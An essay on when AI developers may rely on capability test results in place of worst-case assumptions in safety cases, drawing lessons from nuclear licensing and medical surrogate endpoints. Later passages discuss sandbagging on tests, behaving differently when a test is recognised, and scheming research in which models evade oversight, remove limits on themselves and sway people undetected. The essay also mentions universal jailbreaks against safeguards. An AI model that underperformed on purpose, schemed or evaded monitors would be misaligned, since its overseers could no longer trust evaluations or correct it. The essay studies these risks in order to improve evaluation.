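# Crediting capability evaluations against conservative bounds in AI safety cases

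## Safety cases, worst-case assumptions and credit for test results

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, operators write one to obtain a licence, and a regulator must approve it before they may build or run the facility. Researchers and developers have recently adapted the format for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among new internal processes.

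*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives set how much risk is acceptable. In the paper's sketch for a widely available model, the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more has to stay below one in ten million. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards. A reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses nearly the same definition of a safety case but adds that the argument must be "defensible".

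The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. To make one, a developer needs a capability threshold, the level of capability at which it (or a regulator) requires stronger safeguards. These thresholds come from frontier safety policies, in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well.

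A developer rarely knows exactly where its model stands relative to such a threshold. It can assume the model has crossed the threshold and apply the corresponding safeguards. This assumption is a conservative bound, a deliberately pessimistic assumption used in place of a measurement. Alternatively, the developer can ask for credit, which is permission to rely on a test result instead of the bound.

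As an invented example of the second course, suppose a developer worries that its model could break into a mid-sized company's network without human help. This would take a skilled intruder 40 hours, so the developer sets its threshold at that level. Evaluators won't test the model on a real company, so they build a practice network with planted weaknesses. This is a surrogate test, which stands in for the outcome of concern by measuring something safer or easier to measure. AI evaluators usually call it a proxy task, and they choose it so that failing it indicates inability to cause the real harm. A practice network that would take a person 40 hours to break into is expensive to build, so the evaluators build networks that would take up to eight hours and extrapolate from the results, which makes this a scaled test as well.

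Say the model completes half of the four-hour intrusions, and the evaluators judge that better tools and prompts could at most triple the length of job it manages. The highest capability plausible on this evidence is then 12 hours, so the safety margin is the gap between 12 hours and 40, not between four and 40. The developer must also account for transfer, the step from a test result to a claim about deployment. Staff at a real company might notice an intruder, which makes the job harder than the practice version, but a real attacker may have stolen passwords and several weeks, which makes it easier. In this example, crediting the test result means releasing the model without the strong safeguards because the developer trusts the 12-hour figure and trusts that it will hold outside the laboratory.

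### The ChatGPT agent decision

OpenAI took the conservative course in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks. In the safety report released with it, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the model as High in the biological and chemical domain. It was the first OpenAI model to be treated this way, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. A model is High in this domain if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives "novices", people with a basic technical background, enough additional help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do so.

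The test results were mixed. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, a version of the model that OpenAI had trained not to refuse scored higher than earlier OpenAI models but below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists. On a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, it scored above the 80th-percentile PhD (63%) but below the experts' consensus score (80%). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, picked ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. The agent answered four of them, while the earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could substantially speed up graduate students, but they also found errors that might set a semi-experienced person back by months.

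OpenAI said it was cautious because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements can push a model past it even if none looks important alone. This is a good reason, because judging each model only against its predecessor can miss a large total increase when every release is "about the same as the last one".

Under the Preparedness Framework, this assumption required OpenAI to meet its High standard for security, to prevent theft of the model, and, before release, its High standard for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse weaponisation requests and to withhold detailed help on dual-use biology. It also ran two automated monitors over all of the agent's traffic, banned offending accounts and opened a bug bounty. When the UK AI Security Institute tested these safeguards, it found seven universal attacks, meaning single methods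 that unlock many forbidden answers, and OpenAI patched them. A pessimistic assumption about capability therefore shifts the burden of testing from the model to its safeguards.

The framework sets out a procedure that could have removed the assumption. Each model goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI fixes in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. If the model stays below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is not High. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or wet-lab studies.

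The definition of High suggests a more demanding answer. The most direct evidence would come from novices attempting realistic work with an unrestricted version of the model, compared with a group using 2021-era tools, in a study large enough to rule out any meaningful assistance. OpenAI ran a study with novices for another purpose. Contractors without a biology background took written quizzes on anthrax and abrin, once with search engines and other ordinary resources and once with the agent as well. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and participants used the product with its safeguards on. The result gives some reassurance about the product with safeguards, but it could not have shown that the unrestricted model was below the High threshold.

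OpenAI also credited test results in the same system card. It placed the agent below High in cybersecurity because the agent performed about as well as o3 and could not complete a simulated network attack, with or without hints. In biology, OpenAI assumed High rather than Critical capability partly because experts from Signature Science, a firm with national-security expertise, had found that the agent gave no significant help with designing novel threats. Even when a developer assumes a conservative bound, it needs evidence that the model's capability does not exceed that bound.

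Biosecurity specialists welcomed the precaution, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* presented it as a model for other developers. OpenAI then took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, again without definitive evidence. It later made a similar assumption in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra, and the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security standards. By 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model did meet the threshold. In this case the bound worked as it should, because it protected the company's systems while OpenAI gathered more evidence.

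### Why success and failure on a test carry different weight

Completing a task shows that a model has the capability, but failing may mean either that the model lacks it or that the evaluators didn't elicit it. A safety case that rests on inability has to rule out the second explanation, and doing so is the central difficulty in giving credit for test results.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators using present methods can't rule out that a model is more capable than its test results show. They write that successes establish a lower bound on the model's abilities, but an upper bound would require knowing that the evaluators had obtained its best performance, and there is no principled way to tell. Someone may later improve its performance by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples)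 or by giving it better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. A model that has most of the component skills for a dangerous task might also pick up the missing ones from material in its prompt.

The main example concerns GPT-4 Turbo. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, the model initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. A developer who had credited the first figure, even with a generous allowance for error, would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

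In a smaller case, ChatGPT agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it on two sets of biology questions. The agent began answering after one short reasoning step instead of a long series of searches and calculations, and its scores dropped below o3's. SecureBio noticed the cause because people were watching the runs. From the scores alone, the agent would have seemed weak at the tasks.

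OpenAI's evaluators use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a model that almost never refuses, but the company's Preparedness Framework still describes any single round of such testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Broader measures can also understate capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits that rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more capable through better reasoning without appearing to get closer to such a limit.

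Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception to the argument, in principle, for misuse. There the question is what human attackers could get out of the model, so evaluators only need to be better at this than the attackers. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without refusals or the ability to fine-tune. The exception no longer holds if the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) leak or the developer publishes them, and it is doubtful against a state with large resources. It doesn't cover a model that pursues aims of its own, because such a model might use abilities that no evaluator found or deliberately underperform on the test. Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations fall short of the standard even for misuse.

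The argument seems right about unconditional claims, since no number of failed attempts proves that a model can never do something. But a safety case needs a narrower claim, that these users, with this access, won't reach the threshold during this period. Buhl and colleagues build their sketch this way. They add a buffer for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the computing effort of pre-training, the model's initial general training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. The disagreement is about whether anyone can justify the size of the buffer. The GPT-4 Turbo result shows that guessing the size isn't good enough, and evaluators try to improve on guesses by putting a lot of effort into elicitation and extrapolating from smaller tests.

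### The cost of each error

Refusing credit to a model that is in fact below the threshold means restricting it unnecessarily, which can burden both users and the developer. OpenAI tuned the agent's monitors to catch as much dangerous material as possible and accepted that they would block some harmless work. On a deliberately difficult test set, about a third of what the second monitor flagged was acceptable. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced for Astra adds about 20% in computing overhead. According to InfoCom, the company also said that pausing work on its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. Caution can also reduce safety in some ways, because a restricted cyber model is less available to the people who repair vulnerabilities.

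Giving credit to a model that is above the threshold means releasing it without the protections the threshold is meant to trigger. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible" despite the uncertainty. The errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected. A developer can lift a needless restriction when better evidence arrives, and it can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, though perhaps too late, but it can't recall published weights.

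Comparing the cost of safeguards with the loss they would prevent shows how strong the evidence for credit has to be. Let *p* be the probability, after testing, that the model is above the threshold. Let *L* be the expected loss that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Going without them is cheaper only if *pL* < *C*. If *C* is a hypothetical $100 million and *L* is $20 billion, *p* has to be below 0.5%. A test that leaves a 5% chance of dangerous capability leaves *p* ten times too high.

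Nobody can yet estimate *p* or *L* very precisely, which is one reason to require scores to fall below the threshold by a margin, as some rules for developers now do. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise applies mitigations before a model reaches its thresholds. The developer saves *C* when it wins credit, while most of *L* would fall on other people, so a developer that considers only its own gains and losses will accept weaker evidence than the public should. Buhl and colleagues therefore describe a process in which an independent third party reviews the safety case before it goes to whoever decides on deployment.

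## How other industries replaced worst-case assumptions with tests

US nuclear regulation is a well-documented example of moving from a conservative bound to a measured margin. From 1974 to 1988, regulators required nuclear plant owners to make pessimistic assumptions about one type of reactor accident. They then let owners use realistic calculations instead, under certain conditions.

### Loss-of-coolant accidents

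In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and cooling water escapes from the reactor. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. An emergency system has to flood the core before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, overheats. Owners can't test this system by breaking the main pipe of a working power plant, so they calculate the outcome with a computer model. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) traces the rules for this calculation to public hearings in 1973. From January 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced as regulator a year later, required the calculated cladding temperature to stay within 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). It also limited the oxidation of the cladding and the hydrogen this produces.

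The Atomic Energy Commission prescribed pessimistic assumptions for the calculation in Appendix K to its licensing rules. Owners had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power and that decay heat was 20% above the industry standard of the time. They also had to assume that emergency water injected early in the accident ran straight out through the break. According to the NRC's *Item C-4*, these assumptions made up for uncertainties in the data.

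*Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance* noted that the licensing model could not show what would actually happen in an accident, and that no one had quantified how conservative it was. Boyack and colleagues describe an early study that removed five of the conservative assumptions one after another, which lowered the calculated peak temperature late in the accident by about 700°F.

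The NRC published a revised rule in the Federal Register (1988) on 16 September, effective 17 October. Some later accounts date the rule to 1989, the year of the accompanying guidance. It allowed owners to use a realistic, or "best estimate", model if they quantified its uncertainty and included that uncertainty when comparing the result with the limits. Engineers call this approach best estimate plus uncertainty. The limits stayed the same, and owners could continue using Appendix K indefinitely.

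One commenter objected that the change served only to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that safety factors exist because of uncertainty and should shrink as research reduces that uncertainty. It argued that excessive margins use up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It also said that large pipe breaks are so unlikely that the choice between the two methods has little effect on the risk to the public.

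### Fifty-nine runs

The 1988 rule required a "high probability" of staying within the limits. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) put this at 95%, mainly for consistency with existing engineering practice. But an owner who makes a limited number of computer runs can only estimate that probability. Mendizábal Sanz (2024) notes in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* that the rule did not address the uncertainty in that estimate. A reviewer whose comments are on the NRC's website had already complained that the draft misused the term "confidence limits", and had asked for professional statisticians.

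The usual solution comes from a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1941, originally for quality control in factories. Suppose each computer run draws a random value for every uncertain input, such as the heat conductivity of the fuel. Let *Q* be the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. One run stays below *Q* with probability 0.95. The probability that 59 independent runs all stay below it is 0.95^59, or about 0.048, so the largest of the 59 results exceeds *Q* with probability

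1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.952.

If this largest result is under 2,200°F, the owner can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would be too. With 58 runs the confidence would be 94.9%, just short of the standard. An owner who doesn't want one unusually high run to determine the outcome can use the second-highest result, but then needs 93 runs.

The rule works whatever the shape of the distribution, which is much of its appeal. It assumes that the runs are random and independent and that the analysts have chosen realistic input ranges. In this form it covers a single output, so an owner who must meet several limits generally needs more runs. The owner must also fix the number of runs in advance. If exactly 5% of possible runs exceed the limit, one set of 59 runs will pass about 5% of the time, but an owner who tries ten sets and reports the best will pass about 39% of the time.

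Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticise the method as unstable. They drew 1,000 samples of 58 values each from a distribution whose 95th percentile was 27.7. The largest value in a sample ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, so two equally careful analysts could report very different results. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, add that the largest of 59 runs tends to overestimate the 95th percentile substantially. Both criticisms are correct, but neither undermines the guarantee. In Pál and Makai's simulation, 949 of the 1,000 maxima lay above the true percentile, almost exactly as the formula predicts. Pál and Makai also warn, correctly, that a pass doesn't rule out violations of the limit, since up to 5% of possible runs may still exceed it.

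Even with this method, owners keep some worst-case assumptions. Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026), in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, say that standard practice still assumes pessimistically few working safety systems. They instead weighted each combination of emergency pumps by its probability. With the worst combination they analysed, the reactor stayed within the limit in only 83% of cases. But that combination had a probability of only 0.12%, so the reactor stayed within the limit in 99.98% of cases overall.

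### From small test facilities to full-size reactors

Wilks's rule covers only the uncertainty that analysts put into the runs. If the computer model misrepresents how steam and water behave in a reactor, all 59 runs have the same error. Engineers therefore compare the model with experiments, most of them in facilities much smaller than a power reactor, and have to justify applying the results at full size.

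Analysts first rank the physical processes by importance, because studying all of them would cost too much. In a demonstration for a large pipe break in a Westinghouse reactor, Boyack and colleagues used expert judgement to pick six, including the flow through the break, the heat stored in the fuel, and "bypass", in which emergency water leaves through the break without reaching the core.

The next step is to design experiments in which these processes behave as they would at full size. Engineers do this by matching dimensionless ratios, which are numbers without units that compare one physical effect with another. In ship design, for example, the waves a hull makes depend on the Froude number, which is the hull's speed divided by the square root of the product of its length and gravitational acceleration. A model at 1/25 of the ship's length therefore makes waves of the right shape if engineers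 tow it at 1/5 of the ship's speed. But friction depends on the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed times length, and in the same water the model's Reynolds number is only 1/125 of the ship's. Engineers can't match both ratios, so they match the Froude number and calculate friction separately.

Mismatches of this kind are called scaling distortions, and reactor experiments have them too. A test facility as tall as a reactor but much narrower gets the effects of gravity about right. However, it has too much metal wall for the amount of water, so the hot metal boils off water that would stay liquid in the real plant. Engineers have to document such distortions and estimate their effect.

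The NRC's guidance says that equations fitted to experimental data generally shouldn't be used outside the range of conditions the experiments covered, and that analysts who do so must count the effect as additional uncertainty. Most experiments on whole systems used electrically heated rods instead of nuclear fuel, so plant owners have to add the uncertainty about the fuel separately.

Bypass shows why large tests are still needed. Researchers had data from facilities at 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 of full scale, and from one at full scale. The computer model TRAC predicted that more emergency water would reach the bottom of the reactor vessel than did in the small experiments, but less than did in the full-scale ones. Nobody could have seen from the small facilities alone that the error changed direction with size. When a critic of the 1988 rule objected that the full-scale data were incomplete,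 the NRC answered in the Federal Register that the first full-scale test had shown more margin than the small ones suggested, and that owners had to account for the remaining uncertainty in any case.

Boyack and colleagues then ran TRAC for 184 combinations of inputs, fitted a simpler formula to the results and sampled that formula 50,000 times. For the last temperature peak of the accident, the 95th percentile was 1,336°F. They added 236°F for known problems that the sampling did not cover, including 160°F for a heat-transfer equation that TRAC's programmers had implemented wrongly. The total was 1,572°F, which is 628°F below the limit.

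Conservative models also contain errors. Appendix K listed as acceptable an equation that later research found to overestimate cooling under some conditions. The NRC let owners keep it in models it had already approved, because the other assumptions were pessimistic enough to outweigh the error. But if an owner changed a model and the change lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more, the owner had to remove the equation. A large unmeasured margin can protect against mistakes that nobody has found, and anyone who gives up the margin has to look for them. This seems to me the best argument for keeping a conservative bound even when it looks excessive.

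Many owners did keep Appendix K, and the NRC observed that most evaluations still relied on it when it later revised the 102% power assumption. That revision gave a small credit for better instruments, which had reduced the uncertainty in measuring reactor power. The NRC had already allowed a 1% power increase on these grounds in September 1999. Research can also make a margin below 2,200°F less meaningful if it shows that 2,200°F is the wrong limit. A preliminary draft of the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements And Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed new limits because later studies had found further ways in which cladding becomes brittle.

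### Burnup credit

The word "credit" has a similar use in the storage and transport of spent nuclear fuel. A cask full of fuel must never be able to sustain a chain reaction. Fuel becomes less reactive as a reactor uses it, but US cask designers traditionally had to assume that it was fresh. Burnup credit is permission to count this loss of reactivity. A rail cask that holds 24 fuel assemblies under the fresh-fuel assumption can hold about 32 with burnup credit.

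To get burnup credit, designers have to check the predicted composition of used fuel against chemical analyses of real samples, and the predicted reactivity against experiments with known assemblies of nuclear material. As data accumulated, NRC staff raised the limit on credited burnup from 40 gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium in 1999 to 50 in 2002 and 60 in 2012. Operators must also guard against loading the wrong assembly, because accurate predictions don't help if the fuel in the cask is fresher than the records show.

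### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers often can't wait to see whether a drug prevents deaths, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, that they expect to predict the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and many doctors prescribed them, assuming they would save lives.

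The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. The investigators checked that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, the surrogate, in each patient before randomly assigning patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo. The two drugs more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

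The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, which a count of extra beats did not capture. A surrogate therefore needs more than a correlation with the outcome. Researchers also have to show that when a treatment changes the surrogate, the outcome changes as expected, preferably for several kinds of treatment. Blood pressure meets this standard, since trials of many different drugs have found that lowering it reduces strokes.

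### What the successful cases have in common

In the two nuclear cases, regulators gave credit only when engineers could explain why a test result should apply to the real system and had checked that explanation against evidence close to the real system. CAST shows the danger of skipping that check, because the drugs increased deaths even though the theory behind them was plausible and the surrogate measurements were accurate.

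The applicant also had to account for uncertainty by adding known errors to the calculated temperature and widening the uncertainty for anything outside the tested range. An applicant who couldn't do this analysis could still use the conservative bound.

Finally, the regulator could check the work itself. The NRC kept its own computer models because twenty years of experience had convinced it that independent analysis was the best way to review an owner's methods. Owners also had to report within 30 days if errors and changes in a model altered the predicted peak temperature by more than 50°F in total. They had to add up the size of each change regardless of direction, so errors that cancelled out still counted.

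### How far the analogy with AI holds

AI evaluators can test the actual model they plan to release, as often as their budget allows, an advantage over nuclear engineers, who can't test a large pipe break in a working reactor. But evaluators usually have to scale down the task, along with the time and skill of the people using the model.

AI has no comparable theory of scaling. The physics of heat and flow identifies which ratios matter in a small reactor experiment, and engineers can often tell where the experiment will mislead them. No equation connects success at an eight-hour intrusion with success at a 40-hour one. Evaluators can fit a trend, but they can't derive in advance which changes would break it. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on software exploits with new scaffolding shows what happens when the ranking omits an important factor. The nuclear industry would count the extrapolation as additional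 uncertainty. Without a theory, evaluators have to estimate that uncertainty from how badly past extrapolations have failed, and it may use up the whole margin.

A second difference is that AI models face attackers, who look for weak points. Wilks's rule assumes random draws, which fits accidents such as a broken pipe better than it fits deliberate attacks. Suppose 1% of the possible ways of prompting a model produce dangerous help. A random sample of 59 would miss all of them 55% of the time, while an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. An attacker on a nuclear plant would likewise try to cause the pump combination that Yu and colleagues could discount as a 0.12% case. A random sample therefore can't replace a deliberate search for the worst case when the risk is misuse.

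The 95% standard doesn't carry over easily either. In the nuclear case, it applies only after a pipe has broken, which is very unlikely, and the reactor has other protections. If a developer relies on an inability argument instead of strong safeguards, the test result may be the main protection. With the hypothetical costs used earlier, a 5% chance of error would be ten times too high.

Lastly, water behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may recognise a test (evaluation awareness) and act differently. Other industries have faced this problem when a product's designers had a reason to cheat. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests, and on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. An AI developer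 can't copy that solution directly when the outcome of concern is an attack or an epidemic, so it has to validate its proxy tasks in other ways.

A model's score can also mislead without any deception, much as the surrogate did in CAST. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests will lower its score on a test of dangerous capability even if the model can still do everything it could before. A test that tracked capability well across earlier models may stop doing so after such training, so the developer would have to validate it again before relying on the lower score.

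## The steps from a test score to a claim of inability

Evaluators measure how a model performs on practice tasks, but a safety case makes a claim about harm in the real world. A low score supports that claim only if several other claims are also true, and developers often leave these unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for cyberattacks. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, produced the template together.

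### A template for cyberattacks

The template's top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't quantify this claim because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a probability of harm. They break it down into more specific claims until they reach ones that a test can settle.

A developer can divide a claim of inability into parts, for example by listing the kinds of attack that matter, but must then argue that the list is complete. Or it can replace a claim about the world with a claim about a test, but must then argue that the test represents the world well enough. Writing down these extra claims lets reviewers challenge them one at a time.

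The template starts from risk models. Each one combines an actor, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI model counts as helping if it raises this person's performance to that of the next attacker tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a person or model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. These are easy to grade, because the player either finds the string or doesn't. One set of challenges covers finding weaknesses and another exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. Experiments can provide these baselines, although volunteers may not try as hard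 as a real attacker.

The evaluation setting determines who attempts the tasks. In a human uplift experiment, people work on them with the model's help. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent with its own tools, sometimes with hints from an evaluator. A developer may need both, because an attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

The developer presents the test results only after these steps. It reports that the scores stayed below the pass mark and argues that the evaluators made no serious mistakes and drew out the model's full ability. It also has to consider whether the model was sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming.

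Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters, the safety engineering term for specific doubts that would each break one of these steps. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model happens to do badly on. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models could be missing important ones. The template also assumes three completeness claims without evidence. One, that conventional and novel attacks together cover all cyberattacks, is true by definition. The other two could be false: that a proxy task is adequate if the choice of task and the pass mark are adequate, and that poor elicitation effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might understate ability.

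Every claim in the template is either true or false, but a developer will have more confidence in some than in others. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future. If an argument needs six independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 0.95^6, or about 74%. A model can be harmless even when the argument for its harmlessness is faulty, so the remaining 26% is not the chance that the model is dangerous. But in those cases the developer would have released it without a sound reason.

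### Testing only the easiest attacks

No developer can test every combination of actor, method and target. The template therefore lets developers test only the "easiest" risk models, the ones that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If an AI model can't help with those, it very probably can't help with harder ones either.

This is reasonable if a single scale of difficulty applies to both people and models, but it may not. The least skilled attacker also needs the most help. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that outside testers who examined the model for chemical and biological risks found that it might save time for trained users but gave less trained users little help, and sometimes made them do worse. The benefit to trained users was small, but a developer that had tested only novices, assuming they were the easiest case, would have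 missed it.

The shortcut also depends on a narrow definition of help, because the template counts only increases in an attacker's skill. A model that writes thousands of competent phishing emails could do a lot of damage without moving anyone up a tier, and Goemans and colleagues leave increases in the scale and frequency of attacks to further research. The template also can't rank kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. For these, it relies on monitoring after release and on a plan to take the model offline, but that plan doesn't work once a developer has published the weights.

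Once a model passes the easiest tests, the shortcut no longer applies and the developer has to test it on harder tasks. Failure on these is weaker evidence of inability, because failing a proxy task shows inability only if anyone able to cause the harm could also do the task. Easy tasks meet this condition best. A model that can't explain what a buffer overflow is, for example, won't be much use in exploiting one. But a model may fail a long, realistic task for many reasons that would not stop it from giving dangerous help.

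Google DeepMind's earlier set of cyber tests included 12 hard challenges, each covering a single bottleneck skill. Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it over the company's alert threshold, a score that indicates a possible dangerous capability. By then, Google DeepMind and an outside partner had developed 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

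That conclusion may be correct, but Google DeepMind defines the level as giving "sufficient uplift" to high-impact attacks, and a model could do that by handling most of the stages and leaving the rest to a human. A score of 0 out of 13 is therefore weaker evidence than a low score on the individual skills would have been. The company kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

### Measurements and judgements

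*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the inability argument that isn't specific to cyberattacks. The argument has six premises and relies heavily on a "red team", a group that takes the attacker's role.

| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified ways that users or the model could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the model | Judgement |
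| A model that can't do the proxy tasks can't carry out these strategies | Judgement, with some help from experiments |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them | Measurement |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability at the tasks | Mostly judgement |
| The model will stay incapable during the deployment period, even if it learns or someone modifies it | Forecast |
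| The red team is good enough at finding strategies compared with users and the model | Judgement |

Evaluators directly measure only the model's failure on the proxy tasks. They can collect data on some of the other premises, for example by comparing the scores of people with known skills, but they must then judge whether the data are good enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't understand well when fine-tuning on human demonstrations works as a test of ability. The demonstrations may show one way of doing a task when the model could have succeeded in another. They also accept that a red team will miss some strategies. The developer must work out who the likely attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they might be, and then argue that its red team is competitive with them.

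They propose covering these gaps with a large safety margin. A developer can test easier versions of a dangerous task to find the hardest one the model can complete. Their example of a model with a large margin is GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model so weak that a catastrophe is unlikely. This conclusion doesn't require a precise theory of elicitation, because all the plausible errors combined would still leave GPT-2 far from dangerous.

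For this reason, Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument "strong" in the confidence it can give but "weak" in how well it scales to more capable systems. They expect a model that can automate half of cognitive work to also have some of the dangerous capabilities, such as keeping copies of itself running profitably on the internet.

AISI drew a similar conclusion about its own template. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the institute's post accompanying the publication, calls the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities and says that confidence should decrease as test results approach the threshold. Evaluators then become less certain that the tests measure the capability that matters, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model isn't sandbagging.

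The invented intrusion example shows why this is right. The threshold was 40 hours and the highest plausible capability was 12, so the developer would have to be wrong by a factor of more than three before the model was dangerous. If the same tests gave 30 hours for a later model, an error of a third would be enough, even if the developer's judgements were just as good. AISI expects developers of more capable models to need further arguments, for example that safeguards prevent misuse, although these will usually still include some claim about what the model can't do.

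### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a full inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the argument in detail and credit Google DeepMind with being unusually explicit about the argument's structure and possible flaws.

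The claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming while the company used it internally. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model would need both situational awareness (the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment) and stealth (the ability to get around human oversight) to cause such harm. They think basic situational awareness would be enough, but that the model would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. Ordinary supervision, they reason, has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and AI systems will be under similar supervision.

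If severe harm requires both capabilities, showing that the model lacks either one is enough, so arguing that it lacks both seems to provide a useful backup. Suppose each half of the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But some errors would affect both halves. For example, a model could deliberately underperform on both sets of tests, and the chance of a wrong conclusion would then be closer to 10%.

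Phuong and colleagues ran five evaluations of stealth, in which the model had to achieve a forbidden or hidden aim without arousing suspicion. Eleven more tested situational awareness, mostly by checking whether the model would notice and remove a limit on what it could do. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally performed poorly, except on a test of influence over human decisions, where current models swayed people without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

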